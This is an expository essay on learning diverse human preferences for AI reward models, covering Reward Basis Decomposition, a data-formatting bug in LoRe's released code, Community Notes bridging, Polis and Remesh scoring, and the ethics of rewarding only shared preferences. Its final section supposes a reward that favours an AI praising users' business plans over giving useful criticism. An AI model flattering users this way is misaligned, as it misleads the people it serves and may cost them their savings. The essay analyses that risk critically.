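Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for the components of preference in data that does not record who made each choice. For each of about 550,000 pairs of answers, they subtract the embedding of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these differences vary most. They use each direction as a separate reward. To adapt to a new user, they give more weight to the directions that best predict a handful of that user's choices.

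Apart from a step that centres the data, these directions depend only on how the two answers in a pair differ, not on which one a rater chose. The analysis works from the average of z zᵀ, a table of products of the entries of z, where z is the difference between the two answers' embeddings. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns z into −z, which leaves every product unchanged. The directions therefore don't show where people disagree, and may not even reflect what people prefer. If the answers in the dataset vary widely in length, length will be a leading direction even if no rater cares about it. The user's preferences enter later, through the weights.

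The results fit this reading. On a benchmark with categories such as humour and scientific rigour, Luo and colleagues adapted a small reward model to each category using five examples. This raised accuracy to 90%, from 71% with a single trained reward. Replacing the principal components with 100 random directions still gave 85%, so about 70% of the gain came from having many directions to choose from. The principal components made more difference when the embeddings came from an ordinary language model, where accuracy was 80% with them and 63% with random directions. In both cases, the "users" were benchmark categories, so the experiment shows that embeddings contain many qualities someone might care about, but not how real people differ.

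In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) looked for named features of preferences, such as clarity. They asked GPT-4o to explain each choice in 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. This produced 4,469 labels, which the model then sorted into broader categories. Twenty-one categories each appeared in at least 1% of the comparisons. The most common were clarity (48%), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%).

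More than 89% of GPT-4o's labels fall into the 21 categories. Their abstract describes the categories as capturing that share of the variation in preferences between individuals, but the figure would be just as high if every visitor had the same preferences. For instance, thoroughness and conciseness are both among the categories, which could mean that some people like long answers and others like short ones, or that everyone likes long answers to some questions and short answers to others.

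Vodrahalli and colleagues also showed 50 people some of the comparisons and asked them to pick likely reasons for the original visitor's choice. They picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" about 8% of the time. This supports using the list to describe choices. But they were guessing at strangers' motives, so the reasons they found plausible may not be the real ones.

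### Reward Basis Decomposition

In LoRe and in the reward features method, each user has a single list of weights, which mixes what the user shares with others and what is particular to that user. Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), the method of Eldagla and colleagues, separates them by writing the weights as

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The weights w̄ are the same for everyone, and δ_u is user u's deviation from them. In the example above, Ana's and Ben's weights average 0.6 for detail and 0.75 for warmth. Ana's deviation is +0.4 for detail and −0.25 for warmth, and Ben's is the opposite. The shared weights put answer A ahead of B by 0.45. Ana's deviation adds 1.05 to this lead, and Ben's subtracts 1.05.

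As in LoRe, the features are positions along K directions in an embedding space. If V is the matrix whose columns are these directions, then Vw̄ is the direction for the shared reward and V(w̄ + δ_u) is the direction for user u. The weights can be negative, so two people can have opposite tastes even when K is 1.

RBD fits V, w̄ and all the deviations together by minimising

average loss + λ_pop ‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ × (average over users of ‖Vδ_u‖²)

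The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, and ‖·‖² is the squared length of a direction. The first penalty keeps the shared reward from growing too large. The second penalizes each user's deviation from the shared reward, so a user's reward differs from the shared one only if the difference lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty. A user with few comparisons will therefore have a reward close to the shared one.

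The penalties also determine what "shared" means, because adding some amount to w̄ and subtracting it from every δ_u changes no prediction. The sum of the penalties is smallest when

average of δ_u = (λ_pop/λ_δ) × w̄

Eldagla and colleagues selected the values 0.01 and 10, which make the average deviation only a thousandth of w̄. The shared weights are therefore almost exactly the average of everyone's weights, and RBD's shared component is an average like the one in Ana and Ben's table of utilities.

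The individual columns of V have no meaning of their own. We could replace the directions "detail" and "warmth" with "detail plus warmth" and "detail minus warmth", and change Ana's weights from 1 and 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.25. Her reward for every answer would stay the same. For any invertible matrix R, replacing V with VR and each list of weights w with R⁻¹w leaves all predictions and both penalties unchanged. Statisticians say that the individual columns are not identified. A researcher who named one column "warmth" would be labeling a direction that the fitting procedure chose arbitrarily. Eldagla and colleagues therefore interpret only Vw̄ and V(w̄ + δ_u), which are the same for every R.

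### Testing the method on planted preferences

If RBD finds no personal preferences in a dataset, there may be none, or the method may be unable to detect them. To check the method, Eldagla and colleagues applied it to data in which they had planted personal preferences.

The researchers first created 60 artificial users, each of whom liked some of ten concepts and disliked others. All the users judged answers from the same pool. If each user had judged answers written for them, a single shared reward could have scored well just by recognising those answers. For 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two users preferred different answers.

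On one split of this data, a single reward for everybody predicted 52% of the held-out choices, barely better than guessing, while users' own fitted directions predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate than that of another user chosen at random. Even so, the researchers correctly matched only about half of the fitted directions to the users they came from.

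In the other control, they altered the embeddings of real answers from PRISM. They divided the users into two groups with opposite preferences along one direction and gave each user 15 comparisons, about as many as PRISM provides. Accuracy was 54% without these planted preferences and 83% with them. So RBD can find personal preferences from 15 comparisons per user if the preferences are strong enough.

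These planted preferences were very strong. The weaker of the two reported strengths was half the median length of the difference between two answers' embeddings. If such a difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, its component along each dimension would be only 1/64 of its length. Real personal preferences could be much weaker and still matter to people.

In both controls, the planted preferences were also linear directions in the embeddings RBD uses, so the controls don't test whether RBD would find a preference that the embeddings don't represent.

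### Results on real raters

For the main test, Eldagla and colleagues used 200 raters from Community Alignment with a median of 225 pairs each. The embeddings came from Skywork, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, which also served as the non-personal baseline. Skywork by itself predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices. RBD predicted about 67%, a gain of 3.0 percentage points on average over five runs at each of several values of K. (A separate single run on the same raters gave a gain of nearly 7 points, so the size of the improvement is less certain than the small spread between the five runs suggests.)

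The researchers then set every δ_u to zero, leaving only the shared reward. Accuracy changed by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the whole gain came from the shared direction.

On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a user's own direction predicted that user's choices no better than another user's direction did. Removing the penalty on the personal terms, in case it had shrunk them too much, didn't help, and neither did limiting the test to raters with at least 200 or 250 pairs.

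They also tried the method on 60 raters left out of the original fitting. For each new rater, they fitted only δ_u, using between 5 and 50 pairs, and kept everything else fixed.

| Pairs from the new rater | Skywork alone | Shared direction only | With personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 63.8% | 66.6% | 66.1% |

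The shared direction predicted new raters' preferences about as well as those of the raters it was fitted to. Adding personal weights never improved the predictions, and with very few pairs it appears to have made them slightly worse by fitting noise.

The shared direction is also stable. When the researchers split 941 Community Alignment raters in half and fitted a direction to each half, the two directions predicted the second half's choices almost equally well (67.0% and 67.2%). As with the beauty ratings, this shows that the average is reliable, but it doesn't by itself show that the raters are alike.

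A direction fitted to PRISM does not carry over well to other data. It predicted 59.8% of the held-out choices in Community Alignment, compared with 63.6% for Skywork. The PRISM raters' shared preferences are therefore not simply those of people in general, although the two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers.

It is hard to say what the shared direction rewards. The researchers compared it with directions for eleven concepts and found weak positive matches with several, including confidence, helpfulness and fluency. They derived each concept's direction from contrasting examples written by a language model, and the result depended on which model they used. For repetition, examples from two models gave directions that were partly opposed. Longer answers were not consistently more popular, so the shared direction isn't just a preference for length.

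### The fault in LoRe's released code

Eldagla and colleagues ran LoRe on the same data, using the code its developers released. LoRe was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than Skywork, although its developers had reported much higher accuracy. Most of the discrepancy seems to come from a mistake in how the code prepared the data.

The code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a Python list containing the text. When the code converted both into input for the language model, the rejected answer kept the list's brackets and quotation marks. LoRe could therefore identify the rejected answer by its punctuation, without learning anything about what people liked.

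Testing on held-out comparisons, which usually exposes a model that has learned something irrelevant, could not do so here because the held-out answers had the same punctuation differences as the training answers. With those differences present, LoRe correctly predicted about 98% of held-out choices. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers in each comparison the same way, it predicted about 59%, no better than the base reward model. They report that private correspondence with LoRe's developers also points to the preprocessing as the cause.

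They corrected a second fault. LoRe has an optional penalty that keeps its directions close to the base model's reward, but the code had loaded a column of numbers from inside the language model instead.

The corrected comparison still provides little evidence about personal weights. LoRe correctly predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones, so it had largely memorised the training data. With K set to 1, which gives LoRe no personal weights, LoRe nearly matched Skywork. RBD beat LoRe on this dataset mainly because its penalties prevented this kind of overfitting.

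### Studies that find a benefit from personal weights

Other researchers have reported gains from personal weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) compares several personalized methods with a standard reward model that treats everyone alike. The paper's own method represents each user by a range of plausible preferences rather than one exact list of weights. The range is wider for users who made few or inconsistent choices, and training gives less influence to uncertain predictions.

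| Dataset | No personal weights | LoRe | Method of Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 90.4% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| TL;DR, 150 training comparisons per person | 60.9% | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| PRISM | 60.1% | 60.0% | 61.8% |

The largest gain is on PersonalLLM, whose users are simulated with reward models. On PRISM, whose users are real people, the gain is 1.7 points, and LoRe does no better than the non-personal model. The LoRe result, which comes from a different research group and a different language model, agrees with the corrected figures of Eldagla and colleagues.

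The 1.7 points may not all come from personal weights, because the two models were also trained differently. When Lee and colleagues replaced their special loss with the ordinary one, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%, below that of the model with no personal weights. Eldagla and colleagues tested the personal terms more cleanly by setting δ_u to zero in a fitted model, which leaves everything else the same.

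Still, both results could plausibly be right. Lee and colleagues retrained the whole language model, so its features could adapt to differences between users. Eldagla and colleagues used fixed embeddings from Skywork, a single reward model for everyone. In a similar setup, Barreto and colleagues found that refitting the last layer achieved nothing.

### What a null result can show

The RBD experiments are good evidence that one shared direction captures nearly everything this method can predict from these data. They are much weaker evidence that the raters have the same preferences, because RBD got about a third of the held-out choices in Community Alignment wrong. Those errors could come from noise, personal preferences, or shared preferences that the model failed to learn.

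Too little data could reasonably explain why personal weights didn't help on PRISM, which has about 15 pairs per person. That explanation is less convincing for Community Alignment, where personal weights didn't help even raters with 250 or more pairs, though there were only 37 such raters. A model with different embeddings might do better with the same comparisons.

Another possible reason is that RBD gives each person one set of weights and applies it to every prompt. If Ana wants short answers about programming and long ones about her health, these preferences may largely cancel out, making her look as if she doesn't care about length. Vodrahalli and colleagues found some sign that the topic matters. Humour hardly ever explained a choice between answers about computer science, but it did so far more often for the arts and humanities.

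Average accuracy can also hide a large but rare benefit. Suppose 1% of prompts come from people in grief, and personal weights make predictions on those prompts 10 percentage points more accurate. Overall accuracy would then rise by only 0.1 points, less than the variation between runs of RBD, even though those prompts may matter most to the user who hoped for words of faith.

Repeated ratings would help narrow down these explanations. A developer could show the same raters the same pairs of chatbot answers days apart and measure how often each person agrees with their own earlier choice and how often with other people's. If people agreed with themselves no more often than with others, there would be little personal preference for any reward model to learn. If they agreed with themselves much more often, RBD's null result would reflect a limit of the model or the data, and treating the unexplained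 choices as noise would be a mistake.

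## Finding agreement between people who usually disagree

The shared component in Reward Basis Decomposition is almost exactly an average over raters, so a large group has more influence on it than a small one. Suppose 80 of 100 people belong to one camp and 20 to another. A statement that all 80 approve and all 20 reject has 80% approval. A second statement, which 56 of the 80 and 14 of the 20 approve, has 70%. The average favours the first statement, although most people in each camp approve the second.

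Bridging means scoring an item by its approval among people who usually disagree. People with the same viewpoint tend to approve the same things, so another approval from the same camp adds little information. Approval from someone who usually takes the other side is harder to explain by viewpoint, so it is better evidence that the item has some quality both camps value, though opposed camps can also share a mistake.

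### The Community Notes algorithm

X, formerly Twitter, uses bridging to decide which fact-checking notes to display. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Twitter started the programme in the United States in 2021 as Birdwatch. Meta has since launched a similar programme, initially based on X's open-source algorithm, according to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025).

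The algorithm converts the three possible ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each one as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) explains what each term represents. μ reflects how readily raters in general mark notes as helpful, and i_u reflects how much more or less readily rater u does so. The factors f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a viewpoint axis, so their product is positive if the two are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, i_n, is the part of its ratings that the raters' viewpoints do not explain. X uses it as the note's helpfulness score, and Li and colleagues propose it as a reward for training AI systems to write notes.

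For example, suppose μ is 0.2 and a note has an intercept of 0.4 and a factor of −0.6. A slightly generous rater with i_u = 0.1 and f_u = 0.5 should give it 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.4. An equally generous rater on the other side, with f_u = −0.5, should give it 1.

The algorithm works from the ratings alone, and nobody tells it which raters are on the left or the right. It looks for the values that make this total as small as possible:

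sum of squared prediction errors + λ_i × (sum of squared intercepts) + λ_f × (sum of squared factors)

The two penalties stop a handful of ratings from producing an extreme score. Because X sets λ_i higher than λ_f, the algorithm attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint and the rest to the intercepts, according to the explainer *Community Notes by X*.

For example, suppose that every rating of a note so far comes from people with f_u = 1 and is 0.6 above what μ and i_u predict. Any intercept and factor that add up to 0.6 would fit these ratings perfectly. If the penalties on the two are equal, the total penalty is smallest when each is 0.3. If the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy, the total is smallest with an intercept of 0.1 and a factor of 0.5. Now suppose that just as many people with f_u = −1 also rate the note 0.6 above what μ and i_u predict. A positive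 factor would make the predictions for these people worse, so the intercept has to account for nearly all of the 0.6.

*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the main cut-offs. X displays a note if its intercept is at least 0.4 and counts it as Not Helpful if the intercept is below −0.05. In the example, the note would appear only after people from the other side had rated it well. X has changed some details and now fits separate models for some topics, but the basic formula is the same. The system's designers described the heavier penalty on intercepts as risk aversion, because they would rather leave a good note hidden than display a bad one.

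### Why the zero point matters

Another example shows how an intercept differs from an average rating. For simplicity, μ and every i_u are zero, and ratings run from 1 to 5. Four raters have f_u = +1 and one has f_u = −1. Note P has an intercept of 4 and a factor of 0, and note Q has an intercept of 3 and a factor of 2.

| | Each of four raters (f = +1) | One rater (f = −1) | Average rating | Intercept |
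|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Note Q | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 3 |

Q has the higher average because the four like-minded raters gave it a 5. But P has the higher intercept, because Q's is only 3, halfway between the camps' ratings of 5 and 1. The intercept gives the two camps equal weight, although one is four times as large as the other.

The same ratings also support the opposite ranking. The five rater factors average 0.6. If we subtract 0.6 from each, the four raters have factors of 0.4 and the fifth has −1.6. If we also raise Q's intercept to 4.2, the model still predicts 4.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 5 for the four raters and 4.2 − 2 × 1.6 = 1 for the fifth. P's factor is 0, so its intercept stays at 4. Every prediction is the same, but Q now has the higher intercept.

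This happens because a note's intercept is the rating that the model predicts for someone at the zero point of the viewpoint axis when μ and i_u are zero, as they are here. If zero is halfway between the camps, the intercept gives both camps equal weight, but if zero is at the average rater, the intercept is the average rating. Both versions fit the ratings perfectly, so we can't determine from the ratings which zero point is right.

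The penalties determine where zero falls on the axis. The penalty on rater factors is smallest when zero is at the average rater. Moving zero there reduces the sum of the squared factors from 5 to 3.2, but in this example it also increases the penalty on intercepts, because the square of Q's intercept rises from 9 to 17.64. If we keep the predictions and the scale of the axis fixed and weight the two penalties equally, the total penalty is smallest when Q's intercept is about 2.3. If the penalty on intercepts is weighted five times as heavily as the other, Q's intercept falls to 0.84, which is lower than any of the five people's ratings.

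An example with only two notes exaggerates the effect. A real dataset has notes on both sides of the axis, and moving the zero point lowers the intercepts of notes on one side while raising those on the other, so the shifts partly cancel. But the zero point still depends on the penalties and on who is rating, and it determines which notes count as common ground. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that this kind of model recovers each note's true intercept with enough honest ratings, but their proof assumes that the average rater factor is already known.

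The penalties in Reward Basis Decomposition put its zero point almost exactly at the average user, so its shared component doesn't measure agreement between opposed groups.

### What the viewpoint axis measures

On X, the axis corresponds fairly closely to each country's main political division. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, ran the algorithm on X's public data, which by March 2025 contained 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings. They separately estimated each account's politics from the members of parliament it followed.

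In the United States, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had factors on one side of zero, and 94.6% of the notes on posts by Democrats had factors on the other side. Across 13 countries, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used the political position of a post's author to predict which side of zero a note's factor was on. The average AUC was 0.81, which means the predictor ranked a random note from one side above a random note from the other 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In Japan and Brazil, the axis these factors lie on also reflected attitudes towards elites and institutions.

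With only one axis, the algorithm can miss other divisions. Suppose people on the left and right like a note equally, but young people find it helpful and old people don't. If age has little to do with the political axis, the note's factor will be close to zero. Its intercept will be higher when more of the raters are young, and the disagreement between young and old won't be visible in the score.

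### Polis and Remesh

Polis and Remesh, two platforms for public deliberation, divide participants into groups rather than placing them on an axis. Participants write statements about a policy question and vote on one another's statements. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues report in *The Structure of Bridging* that Polis informed Taiwan's national policy on ridesharing and that the United Nations used Remesh in its peacebuilding work in Libya.

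Polis finds the groups from the votes. It fills in each missing vote with the statement's average, places the participants on a two-dimensional map so that people with similar votes are close together, and sorts them into clusters. With Remesh, the organisers usually choose the groups in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians. If a_1, a_2 and so on are a statement's approval rates in the groups, then

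Polis score = a_1 × a_2 × … × a_r

Remesh score = the smallest of a_1, a_2, …, a_r

The statement approved by all 80 people in the large camp and rejected by all 20 in the small camp scores 0 on both measures. The statement with 70% support in each camp scores 0.49 on Polis's measure and 0.7 on Remesh's.

The two scores can also rank the same splits of approval in opposite orders. Blair and colleagues consider groups of 70 and 30 people and a statement that 60 of them approve. If 42 approvers come from the large group and 18 from the small one, both approval rates are 60%, which gives a Remesh score of 0.6 and a Polis score of 0.36. If 30 approvers come from each group, the rates are 43% and 100%, and both scores are about 0.43, which is lower than the first split's Remesh score but higher than its Polis score.

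This is because, for groups of fixed sizes, the Polis score depends on the number of pairs of approvers with one person from each group. There are 42 × 18 = 756 such pairs in the first case and 30 × 30 = 900 in the second. Blair and colleagues call this view of bridging "connectivity" and Remesh's view "proportionality". The first split looks better for finding what people in every group have in common, because in the second, most of the large group doesn't approve the statement.

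Both scores rely on a single way of dividing people into groups, and the results can be very sensitive to which division is used. Blair and colleagues applied Polis's method to approval votes from 2,836 voters in the 2007 French presidential election. François Bayrou, a centrist, had the approval of 47% of them, and his supporters held varied views about the other candidates. Polis's method still ranked him 11th out of 12 because of where it happened to draw the boundaries between clusters.

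### Averaging over many divisions

Blair and colleagues' alternative is to let every statement define its own division. To score statement x, take another statement y and divide the participants into those who approve y and those who don't. Measure how well x does across those two groups, repeat this for every y, and average the results. They call this a mean split function:

B(x) = (1/m) × (sum over all statements y of b(x, y))

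Here m is the number of statements, and b(x, y) is some measure of how well x bridges the division over y. This measure can depend only on x's approval rates in the two groups and on the groups' sizes.

They prove that a bridging score has this form if and only if it satisfies three axioms. Additivity requires that the score of x on two combined sets of statements be the average of its scores on each set, weighted by the number of statements. Anonymity requires that the score not depend on which participant cast which set of votes. Homogeneity requires that the score stay the same if every participant is replaced with the same number of identical copies.

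The proof first uses additivity to split the score into a separate term for each statement y. Anonymity then means that each term can depend only on four counts: how many people approve both x and y, only x, only y, or neither. Homogeneity means that only the proportions matter, and these are equivalent to the approval rates and group sizes in the definition.

Anonymity and homogeneity are mild, but additivity gives every statement equal weight. If nine of ten statements concern parking and one concerns immigration, 90% of the score depends on divisions over parking. The choice of statements therefore plays much the same role here as the zero point in Community Notes. Blair and colleagues accept that their method works only if the statements reflect the population's real divisions. They expect this to hold on platforms like Polis, where contentious issues attract more statements and moderators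 remove irrelevant ones, and they suggest giving trivial statements less weight.

The framework still needs a measure b(x, y). One of their two proposals, pairwise disagreement, develops Polis's idea of counting pairs:

b(x, y) = 4 × (share of participants who approve both x and y) × (share who approve x but not y)

They give an example with six participants and two statements.

| Participant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
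|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves X | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Approves Y | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |

Four people approve X. One of them also approves Y and three don't, so b(X, Y) = 4 × 1/6 × 3/6 = 1/3. The division over X itself contributes 0, because nobody both approves and disapproves of X. Averaging over the two statements gives X a score of 1/6. Two people approve Y, and only one of them approves X, so b(Y, X) = 4 × 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/9 and Y's score is 1/18.

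X scores three times as high because its approvers include three pairs who disagree about Y (participant 1 with each of 2, 3 and 4), while Y's approvers include only one pair who disagree about X. In general, a statement's score is proportional to the total disagreement across all pairs of its approvers.

The pairwise disagreement score is proportional to the square of the approval rate times the average disagreement among approvers, so popularity can outweigh diversity. A statement with 60% approval and an average disagreement of 0.2 scores higher than one with 40% approval and an average disagreement of 0.4, because 0.36 × 0.2 is more than 0.16 × 0.4. In data from the 2002 French election, pairwise disagreement put Lionel Jospin first, with 40% approval. Jean-Pierre Chevènement, who had 30% approval but more varied supporters, came first under both Polis's method and a mean split version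 of Remesh's minimum, which is part of the researchers' other proposal.

The choice of score affects which opinions look shared. In a Polis discussion of Seattle's $15 minimum wage, the top comment by pairwise disagreement called the policy a good but imperfect start on income inequality (72% approval). The top comment by the minimum-based score said businesses shouldn't pay less than a livable wage (63%), and the top comment by Polis's method said customers would have to pay more (59%).

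Mean split scores do have an advantage when votes are missing. Participants in Polis discussions see only some of the statements, and the median public dataset contains only 15.5% of the possible votes. Blair and colleagues hid votes at random from the French data and compared each method's ranking with its ranking on the full data. The mean split rankings stayed close to their full-data versions, but Polis's moved noticeably further from theirs once fewer than half the votes remained. When the researchers instead hid votes as Polis's system for choosing statements would, Polis's ranking with few votes left tended to be the reverse of its full-data ranking. These tests measure stability, so they don't show which method is best at finding common ground.

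### Notes on divisive subjects

A test that requires agreement between opposed people will often produce no result on the subjects that divide them most. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 11.97% of the notes arguing that a post was misleading reached Helpful status, which X requires before displaying a note. Another 2.81% reached Not Helpful status, and the remaining 85.22% never had enough ratings from people with different viewpoints to reach either.

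Notes about elections did worse than notes overall in the period from a month before each election to a week after it.

| Election | Election notes reaching Helpful status | All notes reaching Helpful status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, 39% of notes reporting scams, fraud and impersonation reached Helpful status. There were also large differences between accounts. Of the posts from Elon Musk's account that attracted notes, 3% had one that reached Helpful status. For Kamala Harris's campaign account, the figure was less than 0.1%. (The figures for accounts leave out posts that their authors had deleted, and authors are more likely to delete a post after X displays a note on it.)

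Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the algorithm systematically undermoderates divisive content. Their figures show that fewer election notes appear, but not how many of the hidden notes were accurate. Partisans may write worse notes during elections, in which case a lower rate would be appropriate. But the researchers have some evidence that good notes stay hidden. Among American notes that cited professional fact-checkers, 21.3% reached Helpful status, which is well above average, but almost four in five were not displayed.

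Simulations can avoid this problem, because researchers decide in advance which notes are helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated ratings in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* and found that the algorithm suppresses a substantial fraction of the helpful notes. The fraction on X could be different if real raters don't behave like the simulated ones.

Hidden notes may also discourage their writers. Truong and colleagues report that the share of notes rated helpful fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. Writers whose notes never appear are less likely to continue, and the share of writers still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024.

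Defenders of Community Notes point to the notes that X does display. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti themselves cite research finding that these notes agree closely with professional fact-checkers' judgements, that people share the annotated posts less, and that users trust the notes more than warnings from experts. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of Community Notes data, finds that people across the political spectrum appear to trust the notes. ISD attributes this trust partly to the system's openness and collaborative design, but finds that the same features make it slow and limit its use on polarising content.

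Li and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes at X, argue that this trust comes from who evaluates the notes. Professional fact-checking is slow, covers little, and lacks the trust of large parts of the public. On this view, a note that only one side accepted would look like another partisan correction, and showing many such notes could reduce the trust that makes the other notes effective. That is a good reason for X to keep the requirement for its own notes, but it doesn't help readers who see a false claim about an election with no note beneath it.

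The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti object mainly to platforms using bridging as a substitute for expert fact-checking, and they don't propose abandoning bridging. They note that X originally intended the two to complement each other, and that the platform partly determines how much divisive content goes without a note, since it sets the threshold and the penalties. A lower threshold would put more notes on election posts, but more of those notes would have support mainly from one side.

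### Weighting raters by their stability

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) raise another objection in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*. Once the model has accounted for ideology, it gives every rater equal influence, so someone who checks a note's sources counts as much as someone who only glances at it.

Since September 2022, X has separately rewarded contributors whose ratings match notes' final status by letting them write notes of their own. Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that this rewards people for predicting the outcome instead of giving their own opinion. If so, approval from people in the minority is weaker evidence of common ground, since some may approve a note only because they expect it to succeed.

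They looked for signs of this in ratings from before and after October 2022. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained were closer to zero on average. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note's viewpoint matched their own fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

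These changes fit the explanation but don't establish it, because Twitter also made the notes visible to all American users in October 2022 and relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time. Viewpoint factors from different dates are also hard to compare, because the zero point can move as the pool of raters changes. Alimohammadi and colleagues partly deal with this by comparing established raters with newcomers over the same months, since a change in the zero point would affect both groups. Established raters moved about 0.05 further towards the majority side than newcomers did.

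Their proposed alternative gives more influence to raters whose behaviour is stable. It first fits the usual model and records how far each person's ratings are from the model's predictions. It then fits the model again, giving each rater a weight of

1 / (average squared prediction error for that rater)

If the model's predictions are typically off by 0.1 for one rater and 0.3 for another, the first rater gets nine times the weight of the second. A rater who regularly disagrees with the majority keeps their influence as long as the model can predict that disagreement from their viewpoint and how generously they rate in general.

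The researchers tested the weighting on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, using each week's model to predict the next week's ratings. The median error was 28.0% lower than with the standard method, but the mean error was only 5.7% lower. The weighting seems to help much more with typical ratings than with the ones the model gets badly wrong.

Predicting ratings better may not lead to better choices of notes. A partisan who approves every note from one side and rejects every note from the other is easy to predict, so this method would give that person a large weight. A specialist who sometimes spots an error that everyone else missed would look erratic and lose influence. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that their weights give the most precise estimates of note intercepts among methods of this kind, but only if raters report their honest opinions. They leave open whether the new rule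 would make raters more honest.

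## Which shared preferences should count

Even if every rater gave an honest opinion, developers would still need a reason to reward what people agree on and leave out the rest. One argument for doing so starts from the liberal idea that anyone who holds power over other people owes each of them a justification:

1. A reward that governs a system serving everyone must be justifiable to each person.
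2. Only what a person already values can justify it to that person.
3. So the reward should count only what everyone values, which is the shared component.

If the argument works, a developer who leaves out people's personal components is treating everyone fairly.

### Testing the argument

People have the strongest claim to a justification when they can't easily avoid the system. If a hospital uses a chatbot to decide which patients see a doctor first, a patient can't go elsewhere and can fairly complain if it follows values she rejects. When people can choose among several chatbots, a company has less need to justify its choices to each user, just as a newspaper doesn't have to defend its house style to every reader. Coyne (2026) similarly argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that companies may decide for themselves whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because they have property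 rights in their systems and a stake in their own reputations. But he thinks they should seek binding input from the community on whether it takes a stance in political controversies, because that choice affects everyone.

The demand is also impossible to meet if "each person" means literally everyone, since even a value that 99.9% of a billion users hold has a million opponents. Miller (2022), in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, points out that some groups, such as anti-natalists and eco-extremists, advocate human extinction. A reward that they had to accept couldn't even favour keeping people alive.

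The philosopher John Rawls asked for principles that reasonable people could accept, meaning people willing to live with others on fair terms. Under this standard, extremists can't veto a principle, but someone has to judge who is reasonable before anyone can measure what people share.

Premise 2 has a different weakness, because people can accept rules that protect goods they do not share. An atheist may support a rule that protects prayer because she wants the same protection for her own convictions. A defender of the argument could reply that she values fairness, so the rule appeals to something she already values. But suppose everyone supports a rule that a chatbot should help each user with whatever matters to that user, within limits. Under this shared rule, the chatbot would help a believer write a prayer that most other users don't want. So if "values" covers only what people want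 for themselves, premise 2 is false. If it also covers the rules they accept, the shared component can allow for personal goods.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption that isn't in the premises. Suppose a believer and an atheist value two possible chatbot behaviours as follows.

| | Believer | Atheist |
|---|---|---|
| Writes prayers on request | +5 | −1 |
| Writes satire about religion on request | −1 | +5 |
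| Does both | +4 | +4 |

Each of them objects to a different behaviour on its own, but both gain if the chatbot does both. A developer could justify the combined policy to each person by pointing to a different part of it. The conclusion follows only if every part of the reward must be justified separately to everybody, and it is hard to see why people who gain from the whole would insist on that.

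The argument doesn't support averaging either. A behaviour worth +10 to the believer and −6 to the atheist averages +2, but that average gives the atheist no reason to accept the behaviour. A developer who rewards an average, as Reward Basis Decomposition in effect does, can't use this argument without also checking how each person fares.

### Agreement on something bad

Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot to comment on their business plans, and each values useful criticism at 2 and praise at 3. They all prefer praise, whatever their politics, so both an average and a bridging score will favour it. Some may then lose their savings on a bad plan.

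What people prefer can differ from what is good for them. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives the example of someone who prefers to keep smoking although stopping would be better for them on the whole. Mongin criticises the Pareto principle, which requires society to prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. He takes more seriously the welfare principle that society should choose an option if it makes everyone better off. If everyone prefers flattering answers from an AI, flattery satisfies the Pareto principle but may well fail the welfare principle.

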